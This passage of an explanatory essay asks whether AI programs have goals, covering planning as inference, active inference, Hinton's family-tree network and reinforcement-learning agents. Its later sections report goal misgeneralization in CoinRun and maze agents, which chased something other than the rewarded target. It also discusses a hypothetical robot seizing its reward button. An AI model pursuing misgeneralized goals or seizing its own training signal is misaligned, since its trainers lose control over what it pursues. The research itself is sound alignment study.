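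The network alone has no represented goal, since being late and being on time are just two possible values of a variable. Combined with a standing instruction to enter "on time", it does have a represented goal, because the instruction specifies an outcome and guides what the robot does. The combined system also chooses a route because of its predicted result, and it adapts. If building work cuts the corridor's chance of success to 0.1 and someone updates the network, the same instruction leads the robot to take the lift. The person who wrote the instruction set the goal. In Cooper's version, the table for Success also contains part of the goal, because it ranks the outcomes.

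The starting probabilities of the actions can also express a preference, because a low starting probability in effect penalizes an action. If the corridor started at 0.1 instead of 0.5, its probability given an on-time arrival would be only 0.31, and the program would choose the lift even though the corridor is four times as reliable.

The same method works for a series of actions. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats the actions as hidden variables and calculates their probabilities, assuming that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes a program that doesn't have to list every possible sequence. It works forwards from the present to calculate how likely the agent is to reach each later state, and backwards from the assumed reward to calculate how likely each state is to have led there.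 It combines the two to get a probability for each action in each state.

### Why the answer is not yet a decision

The calculation gives the corridor a probability of 0.8, but the robot still needs a rule for choosing a route. If it chose at random with these probabilities, it would take the lift one time in five and arrive on time in 68 per cent of deliveries, compared with 80 per cent if it always used the corridor.

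Shachter and Peot add a separate step that picks the most likely action. Botvinick and Toussaint instead describe repeating the inference and using each answer to update the policy, the rule for choosing actions. For the robot, the probability of the corridor rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.98, and approaches 1 with further rounds. Both methods require the designer to add something to the original query.

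Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains what the query achieves without any addition. His version gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was "optimal", with a probability that depends on the reward:

P(optimal | state, action) = e^(reward)

Rewards are zero or negative here, so the probability is never above 1. If the result of every action is certain, the answer maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Randomness is part of what the calculation optimises. A designer can reduce the randomness by multiplying all the rewards by a large number, which makes the agent almost certain to choose the best action.

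### Assuming good luck

Levine's formula causes a more serious problem when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe action always has a reward of −1, while a risky one has an even chance of 0 or −10. The safe action is better on average (−1 against −5). But the formula gives the safe action a 0.37 probability of being optimal, which is e^(−1), and the risky action a 0.50 probability, which is the average of 1 and almost zero. If the two start out equally likely, the risky action ends up with a probability of 0.58.

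Assuming that everything went optimally also changes the program's estimate of the agent's luck. The probability of the bad result, given the risky action, falls from one in two to about one in 22,000. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the world as well as over its own actions. He warns that the results could be disastrous if a real agent relied on this assumption.

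The usual correction holds the probabilities of the results fixed and lets the inference change only the probabilities of the actions. The program then averages the rewards before applying the exponential, so it compares e^(−1) with e^(−5), and the safe action gets a probability of 0.98. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) reaches the same answer for a single choice by having the program infer a whole policy and weight it by its expected reward. Cooper's scaling also avoids the mistake here, because it preserves averages. It gives the safe action a success probability of 0.9 and the risky one 0.5.

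Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested a correction of this kind in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. In one task, an agent that could see only the squares around it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps. It succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts without the correction and 89 of 100 with it. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coordination of the steps, so the result does not directly measure the harm done by assuming good luck.

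The corrected agent did worse in another test, a maze with unpredictable movements. It averaged 0.18, while the uncorrected agent always took a safe option worth 0.33. Neither agent ever visited a location that would have shown it where the larger reward was, so removing the assumption of good luck doesn't necessarily make an agent look for information it needs.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, expresses goals as probabilities in a different way. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, propose that an agent has prior beliefs about the states it should occupy, and acts to make its observations fit them. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* gives one reason to prefer this to a theory based on reward. Explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because psychologists define reward as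 whatever reinforces behaviour.

A designer can convert utilities into such beliefs with a formula called a softmax, as *A formal model of interpersonal inference* does:

P(outcome) = e^(β × utility) / sum of e^(β × utility) over all outcomes

The number β controls how strongly the agent prefers better outcomes. If β is 1 and the robot has a utility of 2.2 for being on time and 0 for being late, it "expects" to be on time with probability 0.9. The program then measures how far each plan's predicted results are from this expectation, a quantity called risk:

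risk = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | plan) × ln(P(outcome | plan) / expected P(outcome))

The corridor has a risk of about 0.04 and the lift about 1.36, so the robot favours the corridor. If the designer changes the expectation of being on time to 0.1, the two risks swap and the robot favours the lift.

This differs slightly from maximising utility, because the program scores each route by how closely its chance of getting the robot there on time matches the expected 90 per cent. A third route that always got the robot there on time would have a risk of 0.11, which is worse than the corridor's 0.04. A designer who wants the robot to be as punctual as possible has to set the expectation close to 100 per cent.

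Active inference adds terms to the risk that favour plans that would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The total is called expected free energy, and lower is better. Information therefore has value in its own right, whereas in Pathfinder it counted only as a means to a better diagnosis. Nuijten and colleagues tested agents with and without the extra terms in a T-shaped maze, which had a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere showing which arm it was. Over 200 attempts, the active-inference agent always visited the cue first and always found the reward. The two agents without the extra terms never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

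### Are these beliefs or desires?

Critics object that active inference merely renames desires as beliefs. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. According to active inference, if your hand is by your side and you want to pick up a mug, your brain predicts that your hand is on the mug and gives less weight to sensory evidence that it isn't, until the movement makes the prediction true. But people can watch their hand as it moves and correct its path, which requires an accurate belief about where it is now. Yon and colleagues conclude that a single prediction cannot be both the belief and the desire.

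*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) summarises a related problem that the philosopher Colin Klein raised. If you predict that you will be fed but find that you are hungry, why look for food instead of changing the prediction?

Defenders reply that some predictions have priority. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call them "first priors". Krupnik describes them as innate predictions that the body will stay in its normal states. In his account, the strength of a desire depends on how much confidence the brain gives to the action that would fulfil it. He concludes that there is no need to separate belief from desire.

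This answers Klein better than it answers Yon and colleagues. If the prediction of being fed is innate and hard to revise, hunger will lead to a search for food. But a prediction that resists evidence and causes action functions as a desire. The problem of the moving hand is easier to solve if the brain has one estimate of where the hand is now and another of where it should be later. Yon and colleagues would welcome such a theory, but point out that it would restore the distinction that active inference was supposed to remove.

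The computer programs keep predictions and preferences separate, whether or not the brain does. The program built by Nuijten and colleagues uses one set of probabilities to predict how the world will behave and another to represent the states the agent prefers, whether or not those states are likely.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the preferences matter. Their agents had to learn to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some preferred a particular square at each step, while others preferred only the final corner. All ten agents with strong step-by-step preferences reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. The agents with only a final goal did worse, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering.

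The fall came partly from how the program calculates risk. An agent with little experience of a plan predicts that it could end almost anywhere, and this vague prediction is closer to the preferred one than a confident prediction of the wrong square. Plans that would fail could therefore look good because the agent had rarely tried them. But these agents also explored more and eventually found all six shortest routes.

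Torresan and colleagues note that active-inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to specify their preferences in advance. They consider this equivalent to designing a reward. In their experiment, they chose the corner, just as Nathwani chose Pathfinder's utilities.

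## The family-tree network: learning representations from errors

The family-tree network is a small neural network that Geoffrey Hinton trained at Carnegie Mellon University to answer questions about who is related to whom. In the programs described so far, people chose the concepts, such as the significance of an organism in MYCIN. Nobody gave Hinton's network the concept of a generation, but training produced a unit that encodes it, because encoding it reduced the network's errors. Training did nothing except reduce a measure of error, so reducing it can look like the network's goal.

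*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes the network in detail. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Nature*, 1986) uses the network to illustrate backpropagation, its training method.

### Two families and 104 questions

Hinton drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in three generations. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. In the English tree, Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Victoria's brother Arthur is married to Margaret, and James's sister Jennifer is married to Charles.

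All the information in the trees can be written as triples such as "Colin, mother, Victoria." In each question, the network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third. With 12 relationship words (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece), the two trees give 104 questions. Some have two right answers, and the network has to produce both, as with Colin's aunts, Margaret and Jennifer. Hinton trained the network on 100 questions and tested it on the other four.

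The network has five layers:

1. 24 input units, one for each person, and 12 more, one for each relationship
2. six units that receive the person and six that receive the relationship
3. 12 units that combine the two
4. six units that prepare the answer
5. 24 output units, one for each person who could be the answer

The units in the three middle layers are called hidden because neither the question nor the answer specifies what they should do. The network has 576 connections, each with its own weight.

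To ask about Colin's aunts, a researcher switches on the Colin unit and the aunt unit and leaves the other inputs off. This coding doesn't show that Colin has more in common with his sister than with an Italian grandfather. Hinton chose it to make the problem hard.

Each unit in the next layer converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a number between 0 and 1, as the infection unit did. Only one person unit is on at a time, so the network represents Colin by six numbers, which depend on the six weights leading from his input unit. Language models also turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. According to the University of Toronto's biography of Hinton, he was the first to use backpropagation to learn word embeddings.

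### Backpropagation, one weight at a time

The weights start as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, so the first answers are meaningless. Backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

The error, or loss, is half the squared difference between each output and its target, added up over all the outputs and examples:

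loss = ½ × sum of (output − target)²

Take a simplified unit with one weight and no squeezing. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3.

1. The unit multiplies its input by its weight and predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.
3. The program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. The loss changes at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2 as the prediction increases, and the prediction changes at a rate of 2 as the weight increases, because the input is 2. Multiplying these gives a gradient of −4.
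4. The gradient is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

The prediction is now 1.8 and the loss has fallen to 0.72. Another step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26. The steps have to be small. With a step size of 0.6, the first update would have taken the weight to 2.9 and raised the loss to 3.92.

Hidden units are harder to train because they have no targets. Suppose the input of 2 is the output of a hidden unit, which multiplied an input of 1 by a weight of 2. The prediction changes half as fast as the hidden unit's output, because the weight between them is 0.5. The loss therefore changes at a rate of −2 × 0.5 = −1 with respect to that output. Multiplying this by the hidden unit's input of 1 gives a gradient of −1 for the lower weight, which increases from 2 to 2.1. If a hidden unit feeds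 several others, the program adds up its effects through all of them. It works backwards one layer at a time until it has a gradient for every weight. Hinton points out that this takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

In the full network, the squeezing adds one more factor at each unit, output × (1 − output). This factor is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and almost zero when it is close to 0 or 1, so a unit that is already almost fully on or off changes slowly.

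The program made 1,500 updates, adding up the gradients from all 100 examples before each one. After every update, it also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent, a technique called weight decay, so a weight could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. Hinton added this to make the weights easier to interpret. Without it, the network needed only 573 passes through the examples to bring the error close to zero.

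### What the hidden units learned

After training, the network answered all 100 questions correctly, with outputs above 0.8 for the right people and below 0.2 for everyone else. Hinton thought this unsurprising and was more interested in the six units that represent the person in the question. One mainly distinguishes English people from Italian ones. Another encodes the person's generation, with an intermediate output for the middle generation, and a third encodes the branch of the family. None of these features appears in the inputs or the answers.

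Most of the other units don't encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have similar representations. As a result, what the network learns about one family tends to carry over to the other.

Hinton suggests describing a unit that responds to old people by listing the people for whom it is on, which avoids awkward questions about whether the network really understands the word "old". Described this way, each unit divides the 24 people into two groups, and training searches for divisions that make the right answers easy to calculate.

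None of the six units encodes sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He thinks the list of relationships explains it. Each of the 12 relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, and Colin and Charlotte have the same mother, father, aunts and uncles, so distinguishing them does little to help the network answer questions about either one. If the list had included "spouse", the sex of the person in the question would have helped to determine the answer.

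Hinton ran the procedure twice with different starting weights. One network answered all four test questions correctly and the other answered three. The Nature paper mentions only the perfect score. In testing, he counted an output as correct if it was on the correct side of 0.5, a looser standard than he used in training. Eight answers are not many, but a program that had only learned which people and answers go together would have done badly, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer during training.

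### Is a low loss the network's goal?

Both papers call the target outputs "desired". Drew McDermott's warning about naming part of a program "GOAL" applies here too, because it was the researchers who desired those outputs.

The training program calculates the loss outside the network by comparing the network's outputs with a table of correct answers. The network doesn't receive the table or the loss as an input, and none of its units represents either. After training, the network can answer questions without anyone calculating a loss.

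Suppose someone then edits the table so that Colin's aunts are Sophia and Maria. The loss measured against the new table is higher, but the network still answers "Margaret and Jennifer". Editing a chess program's test for checkmate would change how it plays, because the program uses the test to choose its moves.

The loss helped determine the weights, but that doesn't mean the weights contain a description of it. Similarly, the holes in a sieve determine which grains of sand pass through, but the grains contain no description of the holes.

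The loss also doesn't fully predict how a network will answer new questions. Hinton trained two networks with the same loss function on the same 100 examples, but one failed a test question and the other did not. Assuming that each network tries to answer questions about these families correctly would have predicted seven of the eight test answers, which gives some support for attributing a behavioural goal to them. That goal goes beyond the loss, which covered only the training questions. Hinton also acknowledged that he had no general theory of how to generalise from a set of examples. He judged the test answers by the structure that people attribute to families.

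The case for having a goal is much stronger for the training program than for the network. The program is a difference-engine in Minsky's sense, because it holds a table of the right answers and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to them. It also chooses each change to the weights by estimating how that change will affect the error. If someone scrambled a few weights halfway through training, the program would start correcting them. The network and the training program together therefore have a represented goal, which the researchers supplied, but the network no longer has it once the two are separated. Similarly, the hospital robot's Bayesian network had a goal only when combined with an instruction to enter "on time".

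### Can selection give the network a purpose?

Someone who thinks the network has purposes can accept all of this and appeal to theories that explain purposes by selection. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, although nothing in the heart represents that purpose. If training is a form of selection, it could give the network's parts purposes that last after training stops.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend this view for language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that the function of a pattern of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Training steps, unlike mutations, are not random, but they consider this difference irrelevant because evolution and training both create a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

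Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes more precisely what selection requires. A system's features must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and a state must last about as long as the states just before it. He argues that neural networks meet these conditions because weights change quickly when they produce large errors and hardly at all when they produce small ones, so good weights persist. He answers the objection that training steps are not fully random by arguing that animal breeders also steer variation, yet still practise selection.

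Hinton's network fits this account less well than modern networks do. The randomness in Arthur's account comes from training on a random selection of the data at each step, whereas Hinton's program used all 100 examples every time. After its random start, the procedure was deterministic.

*A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or retention within a population. This definition doesn't require reproduction, but it does require a population, and a single network is not a population of networks. Its 576 connections may count as a population, though. Weight decay kept shrinking all their weights, and only the connections that helped to reduce the error stayed strong. That looks like differential retention, but it would be odd if the network's purposes depended on a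 step that Hinton added to make its weights easier to read.

Suppose the reply succeeds anyway. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold, much as Dretske does, that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about it and has a history, such as learning, that gives it the function of doing so. The unit that encodes generation seems to meet both conditions, at least for the small world of the two trees. Its output varies with a person's generation, and training shaped its weights this way because that reduced the error. Weight decay provides some evidence that the rest of the network uses the unit, since its incoming weights would otherwise have shrunk. If damage made the unit respond identically to everyone, we could reasonably say it was malfunctioning.

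The designers intended the network to complete triples, but they didn't intend any unit to track generations. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes several rival accounts of what gives an artefact its function, including designers' intentions, users' practices, a part's role in a larger system, and a history of selection and use. The unit's function of tracking generations has to come from its role or its history. The reply is right to the extent that the network may have functions its designers didn't specify.

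But a function is not necessarily a goal. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is left, and it can malfunction, but it does nothing to keep the tank full. The generation unit is like the gauge. Reducing the loss is not its function either, just as a heart's function is to pump blood and not to spread genes, even though spreading genes is why hearts exist.

Selection can produce goals as well as functions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an organism's instinctive values as its internal representation of the demands of natural selection. Pain, for example, ranks situations as better or worse and changes what the animal does, as when it steers the animal away from a thorny bush. Hinton's network has no state that ranks a wrong answer as worse than a right one, and it doesn't compare possible answers by their consequences.

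Some philosophers of biology would also reject the comparison with hearts. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains their view that an organism's parts have purposes of their own because they help to maintain the organism, which in turn maintains them. In their view, a hammer or a thermostat has only the function that a designer or user assigns to it. During training, right answers protected the network's weights from change, but only because the training program worked that way. After training, the network stays the same whether it answers correctly or not.

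### Value judgments in examples, labels and errors

The network learned its weights from examples, so its builders' judgments are harder to find than those in MYCIN's rules. Some are in the choice of examples. Hinton called his families a "very conventional domain", with every parent married to the other parent and no stepmothers or half-brothers. A network trained on these examples has no output that distinguishes a stepmother from a mother. The choice of words also mattered, since leaving out "spouse" was probably enough to stop the network from encoding people's sex.

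Labels determine which answers training will favour. Under Hinton's labels, Margaret and Jennifer are equally correct answers for Colin's aunt, although Margaret is his aunt only by marriage. Naming only one of them is a mistake. Hinton mentions that a different kind of network could reasonably have picked one of the possible answers at random.

These decisions are harmless in a puzzle about families, but similar ones matter more in a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how human workers rank a language model's answers by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness, and how developers then use rewards to train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. They argue that this training gives the model the function of making true statements, which training it to predict the next word may not do by itself. The workers' instructions therefore also help determine what counts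 as a good answer for the model.

The loss function reflects a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. Hinton counted any output above 0.8 as perfect for a right answer and any output below 0.2 as perfect for a wrong one. He squared any other error, so an error of 0.4 counted four times as much as an error of 0.2. Naming the wrong person counted as much as leaving out the right one.

A hospital might not want to treat the two kinds of error equally. Suppose 30 per cent of patients with certain findings have an infection, and a network has to give the same output, y, for all of them. With an ordinary squared error (leaving out the factor of ½), the average loss is:

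0.3 × (1 − y)² + 0.7 × y²

This loss is lowest when y is 0.30, the true probability of infection. If the designers want errors on infected patients to count ten times as much, they multiply the first term by 10. The loss is then lowest when y is 3/3.7, or about 0.81, although the patients and labels are the same.

Someone who reads 0.81 as a probability will badly overestimate the risk. The number combines how likely an infection is with how much it matters, as MYCIN's certainty factors did. The designers could instead keep the ordinary loss and recommend treatment when the output exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In this example, that gives the same decisions as the weighted loss with a cut-off of 0.5, but it keeps the probability separate from the value judgment, as Pathfinder did, so a doctor who disagrees about the harm of a missed infection can change the cut-off without retraining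 the network.

Natural selection can produce a similar bias. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often detect predators that are not there, because a false alarm harms them far less than missing a real predator.

### Learned features in larger networks

Hinton could examine the weights leading into six units one by one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 100 billion weights, so researchers need other methods, such as training a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read information from the first network's activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, although the training data never included a board. A probe might find information that the network doesn't use,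 so researchers also edit the activity and check whether the network's moves change to match. Such edits did change Othello-GPT's output.

Researchers have also found learned features in commercial language models, but it is often unclear how to divide a model's activity into features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced internal mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the features in each layer to predict those in the next,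 which makes it easier to follow a feature through the network. However, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that seem clear can hide several meanings or duplicate one another, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well without its features being reproducible. A feature that appears in one analysis and not in the next may reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Even a reliable feature for fear would show only that the model represents fear, not that it fears anything or has a goal of avoiding what it fears.

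## Networks trained by reward: the CoinRun and maze experiments

Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it act and rewarding some of the results. Hinton's family-tree network learned from a table of right answers, but a network trained by reinforcement receives only a number that is higher when things go well. Researchers have used the method to train networks that play video games, cross mazes and solve puzzles. These networks visibly head for things, as if they had goals. In several experiments, a network headed for something other than what its trainers had rewarded.

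### How reward changes a network

A policy network takes in an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and outputs a probability for each possible action. A program picks an action at random using those probabilities, the game advances, and the network receives the next image. When the game ends, the program adds up the rewards, numbers that researchers assign to events such as collecting a coin. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

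*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes the aim of a simple algorithm called REINFORCE as finding the weights that give the highest average reward for the network's own outputs. For a single action, the update is:

new weight = old weight + step size × reward × gradient of ln P(action taken)

Backpropagation calculates the gradient, as it did for Hinton's network. For example, a network with a single weight, w, might move right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise move left. If w starts at 0, each move has a probability of 0.5. If the network then moves right and collects a coin worth 10, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of moving right rises to 0.62. A second coin would raise it to 0.71. If the network moves left and gets no reward, the weight stays the same.

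A real game involves many actions, and the simplest version of REINFORCE multiplies all their gradients by the total reward. A pointless hop on the way to the coin therefore becomes more likely too. Useful actions gain more probability in the long run because they occur more often in games that end in a reward.

The reward is a multiplier in this calculation, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. If two strategies earn the same reward in every training game, the rewards don't favour either one.

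### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

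Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Dying or getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from choosing the wrong reward. The researchers rewarded the coin, as they intended, and the agent scored badly when it ran past it. If they had rewarded moving right by mistake, the same behaviour would have scored well.

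When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often in the tests, and raising that share helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find it anywhere. The update rule would lead us to expect these results, because an agent that runs past the coin in such training sometimes loses a reward.

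Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. These agents needed more varied training than the CoinRun agents did, and kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. One agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used the same broad type of network to train agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and found that they tended to follow shape more than colour.

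### A goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have had no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping when something was in the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a crude program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. When the coin was placed at random, the trained agent collected it in 59.1 per cent of levels and the crude program in 55.5 per cent. They think the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. They trained another agent with a different method, which used one extra piece of human feedback about the right goal. That agent went back for the coin in the same situation and collected 71.7 per cent of the coins overall.

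Habits and goals lead to different behaviour when the usual actions stop producing the usual result. An agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level should stop when it arrives, turn back if it overshoots, and go left when the only route to the end starts that way.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall by making that wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, still moving right, so reaching the end was not its goal. "Keep moving right" fits better, but it is a direction rather than an outcome, so the agent never reaches a point where it has succeeded. That is closer to a habit, although a skilled one, since it works in levels the agent has never seen. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent has little opportunity to detour left.

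Mazes provide many such opportunities. An agent heading for the top right-hand corner has to turn away from it whenever walls block the direct route. If it only had a habit of moving up and right, it would soon get stuck in a dead end. Reaching the corner in one new maze after another is therefore much stronger evidence of a behavioural goal.

Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently. The researchers trained 108 agents to find either one object or two objects in turn, then gave each agent the choice between every possible pair of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They summarised an agent's choices by giving each object a score:

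P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, although training had never required a choice between two rewarded objects. Agents that had learned to find one object and then a different one still favoured features of the first. The researchers trained each agent only once, on small mazes, but the number of agents makes a fluke unlikely.

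This is good evidence that the agents had behavioural goals, but it doesn't show what produces them. A moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps also ranks lamps consistently. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test that compares describing a system as an agent with a goal to describing it as a device without one, but they could calculate it only for artificial paths in a simple grid. Looking inside a network is a more direct way to find out.

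### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network had 3.5 million weights and had been trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 new mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separated at some point. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them and often went to the corner in the others.

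In 82 per cent of mazes, a statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. The network was therefore more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away but further off in a straight line.

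About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers recorded in another maze. The network's top-ranked move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

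They also set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value. The network often headed for the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore track the cheese too.

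Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. More cautiously, the channels can be read as representing where the cheese is. Moving a biscuit redirects a dog without changing what the dog wants, and editing a channel seems to redirect the network in the same way. Subtracting the signal for cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese, which supports this reading. The channels count as part of a represented goal only together with the later weights that turn "cheese here" into "go there". Those weights are harder to find, and the study did not isolate them.

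### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and it helps to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network had learned to do this. The network wasn't given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It had a grid-shaped memory and performed several rounds of calculation before each move.

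Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They looked for plans with probes, the small classifiers that other researchers used to find the board in Othello-GPT. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way the player would push the box. Both probes used only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square, but they did far better than probes that used the visible board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps at the start of a game, giving it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

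To test whether these plans affect the network's moves, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the network took the short route. They edited its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits with random patterns.

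| Layer edited | Player takes long route | With random patterns | Box takes long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual examples in which the network drops an unworkable route and finds another.

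Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how this could happen. They studied a separately trained network with the same design and could read its plans directly from particular channels, called path channels, without probes. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will later move right. Clearing the path channels' stored contents reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. There were fewer of the other channels, but clearing an equal number of path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

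The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. The weights that extend a path encode where each push would move a box. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks. They also used their account to improve the original network, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. After they made the path-extending weights 40 per cent stronger, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

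Working backwards from a target resembles MYCIN's backward chaining, but nobody wrote the procedure for the network. It also makes the Sokoban network's represented goal much clearer than the maze network's, because the target squares mark where the boxes should end up and the network builds its plan from them. The network's grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid unusually well, and Bush and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

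### Does a network seek reward?

None of these networks showed any sign of pursuing reward itself. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should expect this. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not be about reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later the robot learns that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button, because its training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. It might even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

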